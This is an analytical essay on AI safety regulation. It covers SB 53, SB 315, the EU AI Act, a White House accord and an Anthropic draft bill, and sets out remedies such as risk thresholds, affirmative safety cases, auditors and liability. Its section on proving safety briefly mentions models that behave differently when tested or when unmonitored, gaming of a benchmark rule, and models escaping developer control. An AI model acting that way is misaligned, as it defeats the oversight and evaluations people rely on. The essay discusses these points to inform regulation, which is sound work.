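Suppose company A promises in its framework to release a model only if outside testers put the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, while company B promises to release a model only if it considers the risk acceptable. The testers then estimate the chance at 1 in 5,000 for both companies' models. Company A would break the law by releasing its model, because it would violate its own framework, but company B could legally release its model if it considered that risk acceptable.

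So the law gives developers a reason to be vague, even in smaller promises. Anthropic once finished a set of tests three days late under its own policy, and under SB 53 a lapse like that could be a violation. A company that had promised to test its models "regularly" would have had no deadline to miss. A cautious lawyer would probably prefer that wording, although a specific deadline is more useful to everyone else.

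The fines may be too small to give developers much reason to keep their safety promises. The smallest developers that the main duties cover have revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so a first fine of $1 million is less than a day's revenue. Delaying a release by a week to keep a promise could easily cost more than the fine for breaking it. But if a court found that a company had ignored its own safety policy, the company might also lose customers, and the finding might help people who sue it.

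A developer may also lower its own safety standard. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no authority has to approve the change. This requirement would not have stopped any of the reductions that developers made in 2025 and 2026, but it does prevent a company from making such reductions without telling the public.

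SB 53 is stricter about lying. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If a company's tests suggested a 5% chance of a disaster and it published a figure of 0.1%, it would probably be breaking the law. If it called the disaster "very unlikely", the case would be harder, because some people would describe a 5% chance that way. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

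The ban on false statements does not restrict what level of risk a company chooses to accept. A company could make the terrible decision to accept a 5% chance of disaster without violating the ban, as long as it reported that risk accurately.

### What an Illinois auditor can check

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor must be able to see all the materials reasonably needed for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

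The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that contains the framework duty. That includes whether the developer followed its own framework, so what the auditor can establish depends on how the developer wrote it. Here are four sentences that a framework might contain:

| Sentence in the framework | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release." | The dates of the tests and the release |
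| "An outside laboratory repeats these tests." | The contract and the laboratory's results |
| "We release a model only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000." | The company's estimate, and how it arrived at it |
| "We release a model only if we judge the risk acceptable." | Whether somebody made and recorded that judgment |

An auditor could do good work on the first three. With its wide access, it might find that a company built five models of the same risk and used the one with the lowest estimate. An outsider who saw only the published figure could not discover this. The auditor might also find that a safety team objected to a release and that nobody recorded why the company went ahead.

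For the fourth sentence, the auditor can confirm only that the company did what it said. If the chief executive signed a note calling a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe acceptable, the company complied with its framework. An auditor might well object to that figure, but the law doesn't provide a stricter one. The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. Its recommendations cover how to improve compliance, so a company with a very weak framework could get an excellent report.

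That is less of a problem if readers understand what the audit report covers, but they may take a clean audit to mean that the model is safe, as they might with a bank's audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and a careful reader could then compare the frameworks of two companies that both passed.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a State Assembly committee's analysis. The final law only requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, so a developer could apparently comply by writing that it seldom uses them.

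### "Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care"

A year earlier, California's legislature had tried to regulate how safe models had to be. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, dealt with models that could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Earlier versions required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of such harms. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care".

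Many people in the industry objected to "reasonable assurance" because they took it as a demand to prove a negative. A developer cannot test everything that millions of users might do with a general-purpose model, and it has even less control over a model that anyone can download and modify. Supporters replied that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, but nobody could point to a body of cases showing how much assurance would be enough.

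"Reasonable care" had the advantage of being familiar, since courts have long applied it in negligence cases. Some supporters of the bill thought it weakened the duty. Courts deciding what care was reasonable often look at what similar companies do, so if every developer tests its models for two weeks, two weeks may start to look reasonable. These supporters also pointed out that companies already owe people reasonable care under ordinary law. Opponents still thought the phrase too uncertain for a technology that had been the subject of almost no court cases.

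Both complaints seem fair. "Reasonable assurance" was stricter but hard to interpret, and the clearer "reasonable care" tied the required level partly to what the industry was already doing.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly for a different reason. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from a technology industry group, summarises his concern as the bill being too broad and "not appropriately risk based". This is an argument from proportionality. It is a good argument about reactors and music recommenders, but less convincing about a model that can help design a virus, where the setting hardly matters. (SB 53, which he signed, also selects models by size.)

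After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 turned those recommendations into law, as the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains. The legislature replaced a vague duty to be safe with fairly precise duties to disclose. If developers behave like the German firms that had to rewrite their privacy policies, they will disclose a lot more, but it is much less certain that they will also make their models safer.

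### Europe's "acceptable" residual risk

The EU's AI Act requires a level of safety for high-risk systems but leaves the provider to decide what that level is. Under Article 9, the provider must take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The Article does not specify who makes this judgment, but in practice the provider does, because it has to set up and run the risk management process. Most systems on the Annex III list don't need an outside assessment before they go on sale, so the first outsider to examine the provider's judgment may be a market surveillance authority, perhaps after something has gone wrong.

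The harms include those to health, safety and fundamental rights. The rules on evidence are more demanding than the word "acceptable" suggests, because a provider has to test its system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act therefore requires numbers, at least for testing. A provider of a hiring tool might decide in advance that the tool may wrongly reject at most 3% of qualified applicants, and would then have to test whether it meets that limit. But the provider could also have chosen 10%, and an authority that disagreed would have to argue that 10% was inappropriate.

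Setting the limit before testing is still worthwhile. A company that tests first can see an error rate of 8% and decide that 8% was always acceptable, which is harder if it has already recorded a limit of 3%.

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised the European Commission's earlier draft of the Article, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They argued that this was unworkable, particularly on a narrow reading, and that it would produce neither trustworthy AI nor a proportionate burden. Suppose a provider could spend €5 million to lower its tool's rate of wrongful rejections from 3% to 2.9%. Under a literal reading, the provider would have to make this improvement because it is possible, whatever the cost and however few people it helped, and then make the next possible one.

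They preferred amendments from the European Parliament that would have required a provider to judge "reasonably" that the residual risk was acceptable. This would allow a provider to weigh costs and benefits, as courts do in negligence cases, and would make it clearer that the decision depends on values. But they did not want to leave those values to providers. They argued that such judgments need legitimacy, which could come from detailed guidance by regulators and from consulting the people a system affects.

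The final text did not fully adopt either approach. It omits the word "reasonably" and requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Under a strict reading, providers could have to do a great deal. But a provider that stops early can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Act has no equivalent of the British "grossly disproportionate" test.

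Technical standards could settle some of what the EU AI Act leaves open. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI, including one on risk management. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, which is one reason the high-risk requirements were postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

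The standards may not specify a level of acceptable risk when they arrive. ISO 14971, the main standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If the AI standard takes the same approach, a provider could comply fully with both the law and the standard while meeting only a minimum it chose itself. This approach has a practical reason, since one standard has to cover both exam grading and waterworks, and no single number would make sense for both.

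### Acceptance criteria in the Code of Practice

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign it and use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation does not appear in the American state laws.

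The Code deals with acceptable risk more directly than SB 53 does. A signatory must define criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable, usually as measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. It must explain why its criteria are suitable, apply them with a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also send its framework and risk reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

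The safety margin is a good idea, but how much it protects people depends on the level of risk the signatory chooses to accept. Suppose a signatory accepts a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe and thinks its estimates could be too low by a factor of ten. With a tenfold margin, it would release a model only if the estimated chance was below 1 in 100,000. If it found this limit inconvenient, it could accept a chance of 1 in 1,000 instead, and the same margin would then allow release at any estimate below 1 in 10,000.

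The AI Office could see such a change, which is the main difference from the American approach. A signatory has to justify its criteria to an authority that can question it, compare its answers with other developers', and ultimately seek a fine under the Act. That should rule out the weakest criteria. But the office has no number of its own to compare them with, and a developer with good lawyers could defend a wide range of choices as suitable. The office's influence will depend on whether it tells any signatory that its criteria are too lenient.

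### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement with the US government, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, outside evaluations, and an independent committee of the board to review progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

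The agreement is clearer about who should review the evidence than about what they should look for. A board committee can read a report on the company's controls, but the reported terms set no level of risk at which it should refuse a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House also announced no way to enforce the agreement. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

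Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that the models are very complex, which makes it hard for an outsider to "get into" them. Developers do know far more about their models than anyone else, and a government that lacks expertise has reason to be slow in choosing a limit. Lack of expertise is a weaker reason for never having a limit, because governments can hire experts, as they hired nuclear engineers to deal with the complexity of reactors.

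Opinions of the agreement differ partly because people compare it with different alternatives. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that other questions remain open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it was only "a start". The agreement is probably better than no federal policy, especially if the outside evaluations are good, but unlike the Illinois law, it has no penalty for a company that ignores it.

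### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). California's list also includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

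Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, independent evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask for the model to be blocked, but a judge would decide, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains.

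Some critics took the figures to state how many deaths are acceptable. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that the bill would let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts". Neely, a consultant on AI governance, disagrees in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), writing that a threshold for blocking a release "is not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable".

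Neely's logic is right. Britain's upper limit on nuclear risk determines when a plant has to stop, but an operator whose risk is just below the limit still has to make the plant safer where practicable. SB 53 works similarly on a smaller scale. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at harm to 51 people, but a developer must report a loss of control that injures even one.

Whether smaller harms become acceptable in practice depends on which other duties apply to them. Suppose a model is likely to contribute to a cyberattack on a hospital that would kill 40 people. The government could not block the model under the draft. If a state law still required the developer to take precautions, and the victims' families could still sue, the developer would have good reason to prevent the attack. If the federal law removed those duties without replacing them, the critics' reading would be much closer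 to the truth. This matters because the draft would override some state AI laws. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

The figures also measure only how bad the harm would be. A model with a 90% chance of causing 40 deaths next month has 36 expected deaths, and one with a 2% chance of causing 60 deaths has 1.2, but only the second could reach the bill's limit. Whether it would depends on the meaning of "imminent", which might refer to how soon the harm would come, how probable it is, or both. A judge who thought an imminent risk had to be more likely than not would allow a model with a 40% chance of killing a million people. So even a limit with two exact figures can leave the required level of safety to interpretation.

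Anthropic's figures match those in California's SB 53, but the draft uses them for a different purpose, and a number that is sensible for one purpose can be too high for the other. SB 53 uses the figures to determine which risks a developer's framework must cover, so lowering them would mean more planning and paperwork. The draft makes them a condition for stopping a release, so lowering them would give the government more power over developers.

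Neely also worries that companies tend to propose limits they can easily meet. The worry is reasonable, although a limit that a court can enforce is more than the Joint Commitment offers. A rival federal bill, GAAIA, would give more power to the evaluators' supervisor. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the bill would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation run a system of independent organisations that audit developers.

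### Why lawmakers leave the level open

Many lawmakers have deliberately not specified how safe AI must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, explains why. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that a rule written now may lock in a bad policy, but waiting to learn more may allow serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they did, and gives public bodies some means of checking.

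Legislatures have good reason not to write a numerical risk limit into law immediately. Nobody can yet measure whether a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so a legislature would mostly be guessing at the limit. Companies would then produce estimates that fell just below it, as the German banks did. Published frameworks could show which safety measures work and what they cost, which a regulator needs to know before setting a sensible minimum.

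The other reasons are more political. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and SB 1047 had shown that a governor might veto a law that made developers responsible for the outcome. The newer approach has met very little opposition from legislators. SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The bills differ in other ways, and worry about AI grew considerably between 2024 and 2026, so the votes don't establish that leaving the required level of safety open made the difference. But it presumably helped that a developer could support the law without knowing how safe its AI would have to be.

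The argument from evidence supports leaving the level open only temporarily. In Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser's model, a vague standard was useful only because the regulator later used what it had learned to set a definite requirement. SB 53 makes no provision for setting one later. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Illinois's emergency management agency, whose reports start in 2029, can recommend any change to that state's law. The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as a first step and lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the questions California still has to settle.

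The same economic model suggests that waiting is risky, because California and Illinois are supposed to learn what is reasonable from frameworks that only a handful of companies will write. If those companies expect the states to turn common practice into law, each has a reason to promise less than it could deliver.

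## Ways to fix the minimum from outside the firm

A government that does not want a handful of companies to decide how safe AI should be can limit the risk directly, write detailed rules, make developers prove that their systems are safe, use independent assessors, or make developers pay for the harm they cause. These remedies fill different gaps in a safety standard, and each has a serious weakness.

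### Limiting the risk directly

The most direct remedy is for a public body to state how much risk it will allow, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. Doing so also helps settle which harms count, because a regulator can't write a limit without naming a harm.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues argued for risk thresholds for frontier AI, partly because a company that has just spent a billion dollars training a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, whatever that risk turns out to be. If a regulator has already set a limit, the company cannot choose its own to fit the result.

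Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable. Suppose a developer's capability threshold for cyberattacks in effect allows 50 expected deaths a year, and its threshold for biological weapons allows 5. The developer could probably save more lives by moving some of its safety budget to cyberattacks, but nobody would know this without estimating both risks in the same unit. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to choose their safety measures, so they can adopt better methods as research improves.

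A fixed limit rewards low estimates, as it did for the German banks, because a company that can't change the limit can still lower its estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that regulators check the estimates or that companies split the work among several assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with planning, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and three others could take the steps from growing it to releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily bring the final figure just below the limit.

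This would help, but small biases multiply. If all five assessors work for the developer and each estimate is 20% too low, the product of the five estimates is 67% too low (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At least some of the assessors should therefore work for somebody else.

A more basic difficulty is that even an honest company cannot estimate AI risk very well. There have been few serious incidents to learn from, and nobody has all the relevant information. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them.

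For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A regulator or company would first choose the limit on risk. It would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capabilities to the harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose an AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Analysts think that one group attempts such an attack every ten years, and that an attempt without AI succeeds once in 1,000 times. The yearly chance of an attack without AI is then

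0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Under this limit, the model may raise a group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the capability threshold is the ability to double an attacker's chance. If safeguards keep nine groups in ten from getting any help, the model could raise the tenth group's chance to 1.1% before the added risk reached the limit. The same calculation therefore gives both the capability threshold and the safeguards a developer needs once a model crosses it.

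But the answer is sensitive to how often people attempt attacks. If somebody attempts one every year instead of every ten years, a model without safeguards may raise the chance only to 0.11%. Testers would struggle to tell such a model from one that gives no help.

Koessler and colleagues would express the limit as an absolute increase in risk, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The period it covers also matters, because a limit that counted only the harm in the 12 months after a release would exclude harm from a weapon that takes three years to build.

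Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are so uncertain. A developer whose model exceeded the limit might, for example, have to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to stop the release. This seems sensible if somebody outside the company decides when to set the limit aside. If the company decides, it can find reasons to ignore the limit once it has seen the result.

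### What risk estimates can do so far

One of the most detailed attempts to estimate AI risk covers cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, such as a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

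Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the damage would be about $51 million a year, about five times as much.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps that each work half the time, about 3% of attempts succeed. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, about 8% succeed.

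To find out how much AI changes these factors, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate each factor in the ransomware model if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Each expert made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others in a workshop, and revised them. This process takes weeks or months, so for the remaining models the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

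In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. The size of the increase is much less certain. For the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the language model's. A gap like that can arise easily, since a twofold error in each of the four factors becomes a 16-fold error in the result. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline, and gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it.

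Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the AI available to attackers has improved a great deal since their study. Comparisons within the models may be more reliable. AI seemed to help attackers most with three of 14 kinds of step: getting into a system, running malicious code there, and doing the damage. A company could use this comparison to decide what to protect first, even if the estimated total were ten times too high.

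Estimates for other risks are weaker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common thresholds across companies, applies the same method to biological weapons and finds the evidence "too thin" to support a numerical floor. Ziosi and colleagues point out that loss of control has no relevant history to draw on.

Where data are missing, researchers can ask experts, but the answers tend to be coarse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how severe 272 experts think various AI risks are, and one of its severity bands runs up to a million deaths. A band that wide can help a government choose which risks to study, but it can't show whether a model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

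A regulator could set a limit for cyberattacks now and check very roughly whether a model comes near it. It could also publish limits for biological weapons and loss of control, but no developer could show convincingly that its model met them.

### Writing specific rules

An inspector doesn't need to estimate risk to check whether a company followed a specific rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the principle that frontier AI should be safe and secure with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. The rule specifies what evidence a developer needs. If it includes a pass mark, it also sets a level of safety, though perhaps nobody knows how much risk that level allows.

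Rules can go out of date quickly. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about a ninth of that in two years. A rule that covered only models above 10²⁵ operations would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

Detailed rules also encourage companies to do only what the rules literally require, even when that makes the public no safer. Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that answers more than 20% of a published set of virology questions correctly. A developer could comply by training its model to fail those questions while leaving the rest of its knowledge of virology intact.

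Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up their own expertise. As governments learned which practices work, they would probably turn more of the principles into rules. Some requirements could be rules from the start, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, which doesn't become obsolete when models improve.

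This advice depends on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that AI risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that regulators lack expertise and information. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent better practices but have different incentives from the public, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertain requirements. They write that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

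Most of the assumptions still seem true in late 2026, but the one about regulators' lack of expertise counts against the proposal, because a regulator that lacks expertise and information will also struggle to provide the close oversight that principles need. Without that oversight, a principle is a vague standard with weak enforcement, and under those conditions the company in the testing example did no testing. A government that can't yet supervise developers closely should probably write a few crude rules first and move to principles in areas where its staff can judge the results.

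Regulators can also make rules harder to game by keeping test questions secret and replacing them regularly. They can keep rules current for longer by putting figures that change quickly in a technical standard, which an agency can revise without a new law. With a threefold improvement each year, a compute threshold revised every six months is never wrong by more than a factor of about 1.7, compared with a factor of nine after two years without revision.

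### Making the developer prove safety

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, which neither a limit nor a rule determines. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the evidence shows only that a model's risk is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The company can release the model if the regulator has to prove that it is too dangerous, but not if the company has to prove that it is safe enough.

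*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes putting this burden on the developers of high-risk AI. Regulators would list the kinds of risk that matter and set a limit for each. A developer would then have to present evidence that its activities keep the risks below those limits, as nuclear reactor designers already do. Regulators often require such evidence for much simpler products too, including babies' cribs. The full proposal addresses all four parts of a safety standard, but it leaves regulators a lot of work in deciding what evidence is good enough.

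A law could put every AI system of a certain kind in the strictest risk class until its developer shows that it belongs in a milder one. The EU's AI Act does nearly the opposite when it lets the provider of a hiring tool decide that its tool is exempt. At present, a developer may avoid the extra duties that come with a dangerous capability by not looking for it. A strict default would remove that advantage, because the developer would have those duties at least until it had looked.

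*Affirmative safety* gives eight example limits, including 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They are only illustrations, but they show how easily such a limit can go wrong. They don't specify a period, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day is about 365 times as high as a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year. The risks also add up, so a developer exactly at all eight limits could have about a 1 in 450 chance of contributing to at least one of the eight disasters.

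The main objection to the proposal is that nobody can yet produce the required proof for the most capable models. Tests can't cover everything that users might ask, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Evidence from inside the model could help. A regulator might, for example, train some models in a set of 100 to misbehave when unmonitored, while all 100 still behave well in the same tests. The developer would have to identify the bad ones from their internal workings alone. According to *Affirmative safety*, as of 2024 research on models' internal workings had not produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. Mathematical guarantees for frontier models were also rare.

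Ziosi and colleagues worry that a seemingly successful safety case may create a false sense of safety when people understand a technology's hazards poorly, as they do with frontier AI. A safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of.

These objections are most serious if the strict class forbids any release without proof that the model is harmless. That amounts to a ban on new frontier models, which some people want but which would need a separate justification. If the strict class instead requires tight security, constant monitoring and access only for vetted users, a developer can comply without that proof. OpenAI and Anthropic have already applied stricter safeguards to models when they could not rule out a dangerous capability. A law could require every developer to do the same, and a developer could then use evidence from a limited release to argue for a wider one.

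This would not work as well for loss of control, because a model could escape from its developer's own computers before any release. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know very little about how they make that decision. A strict default would therefore have to apply from the developer's first use of a model rather than its first sale.

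### Using independent assessors

Somebody has to decide whether a developer's evidence is good enough. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom of California signed two laws about who may do this, SB 813 and AB 1405.

SB 813 creates a class of approved assessors called independent verification organizations. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for them. An applicant must show expertise in assessing AI risks and propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an assessor, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading report.

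AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more generally. By January 2029 the agency must set up a public register of auditors. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and must give the company a signed report. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register.

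SB 813 lets developers choose whether to hire an assessor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer that hires an assessor gets a modest benefit in court. If someone sues the developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but does not decide it.

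The two laws help settle who judges a developer's evidence, but they don't specify how safe a model has to be. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish one set of standards for meeting state law and a stricter set based on emerging best practice, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. The final law instead asks assessors to propose their own metrics. Different assessors may therefore require different levels of safety, and a developer could choose the most lenient assessor.

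OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on capability. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them. It argued that a separate Californian system could further fragment regulation while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The trade group has a point, since a company that needs a different audit for every state may spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on safety. To limit this duplication, SB 813 directs the agency to accept similar audits done for other purposes where practicable.

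A bigger problem is that companies usually pay the assessors who examine them. SB 813 allows payment at "reasonable market rates" as long as it doesn't depend on the result, and Illinois has a similar rule for its compulsory audits. But an assessor may still hope for repeat business. Suppose an assessor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If it writes a damning report, it still gets this year's fee, but it may lose the other $9 million.

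Early AI audits often had worse arrangements. Ziosi and colleagues describe assessments that developers called external even though the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what it would examine, and in some cases could block publication of bad results. They list proposals to pay for audits with public or pooled money, have a regulator keep a list of auditors and rotate them among companies, and give auditors a legal right to publish critical findings. In the example, rotation would remove most of the pressure, because the assessor would lose the client next year whatever it wrote.

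An independent assessor also needs enough access to the model. Tests of a model's outputs alone find fewer problems than deeper examinations, but giving outsiders deeper access makes the model easier to steal. Few organisations have the expertise and computing power for this work, so a regulator's list of assessors might be short.

### Making developers pay for harm

Courts can also fix a level of safety, usually after somebody has been hurt. Under the law of negligence, a company has to pay compensation if it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

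B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss from that accident. Suppose an AI developer could have removed a 1-in-100 chance of a $500 million loss by spending $2 million on tests. The expected loss was $5 million, so the developer was negligent.

Some supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, feared that courts would treat whatever most developers do as reasonable. Hand's earlier opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) partly addresses that concern. In 1928, two tugboats towing coal barges ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed storm warnings that would probably have led them to seek shelter. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand wrote that a whole industry can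 be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

An AI developer therefore can't escape liability in such a court merely by showing that its competitors tested their models just as briefly. But the tugboat case was fairly easy, because radios were cheap and everybody could see how a forecast would have helped. In a case about a frontier model, a court may have to decide whether an experimental safeguard would have prevented a disaster when experts disagree about whether it works.

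Strict liability avoids this question because it makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful the company was. American courts generally apply it to companies that blast with explosives. It gives a company a better reason to choose a high level of safety, though it doesn't set a minimum. The firm that skipped a €10 million safety measure because it bore only a tenth of the €50 million harm would now bear all of it, so it would pay for the measure. The firm would also gain less from a low risk estimate, because it would still pay if the harm occurred.

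A victim would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm. That would be almost impossible for someone with an eating disorder to prove about the video feed, which adds 300 cases to the 300,000 that would occur anyway.

Liability also has little effect on a company that couldn't pay for the damage it caused. Suppose a firm worth $2 billion runs a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $700 billion in damage, the estimate for Chernobyl. The expected damage is $70 million a year. But the firm can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $200,000 a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 million a year to remove the risk, although society would gain 70 times that amount.

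Compulsory insurance can help, but insurers can't cover unlimited losses either. American law caps what the nuclear industry must pay for an accident at roughly $16 billion, about 2% of the estimated cost of Chernobyl. The largest AI developers could pay much more than a small firm, but none could pay for millions of deaths. Money would not compensate the dead, and no one could sue if an AI system killed everyone.

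Courts could charge developers for disasters that could have happened. Suppose a model causes a $5 million accident that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $700 billion one. A court could add $700 million to the damages, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it can still afford to. But the court would have to estimate that 1-in-1,000 chance, and it would face the same difficulties as a regulator estimating AI risk.

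### The reactor, the recommender and a frontier model

The best combination of remedies depends on how much harm a system could do and how well people can measure it:

| | Reactor controller | Music recommender | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Derive it from the limit for the plant | Not worth the cost | Use it to set capability thresholds |
| Specific rules | Existing standards for nuclear software | Few or none | Test protocols, security and incident reports |
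| Who has to prove what | The operator proves safety | A user who complains proves harm | The developer proves that weaker safeguards are enough |
| Who judges | The nuclear regulator | A court, if there is a dispute | A regulator, with assessors it assigns |
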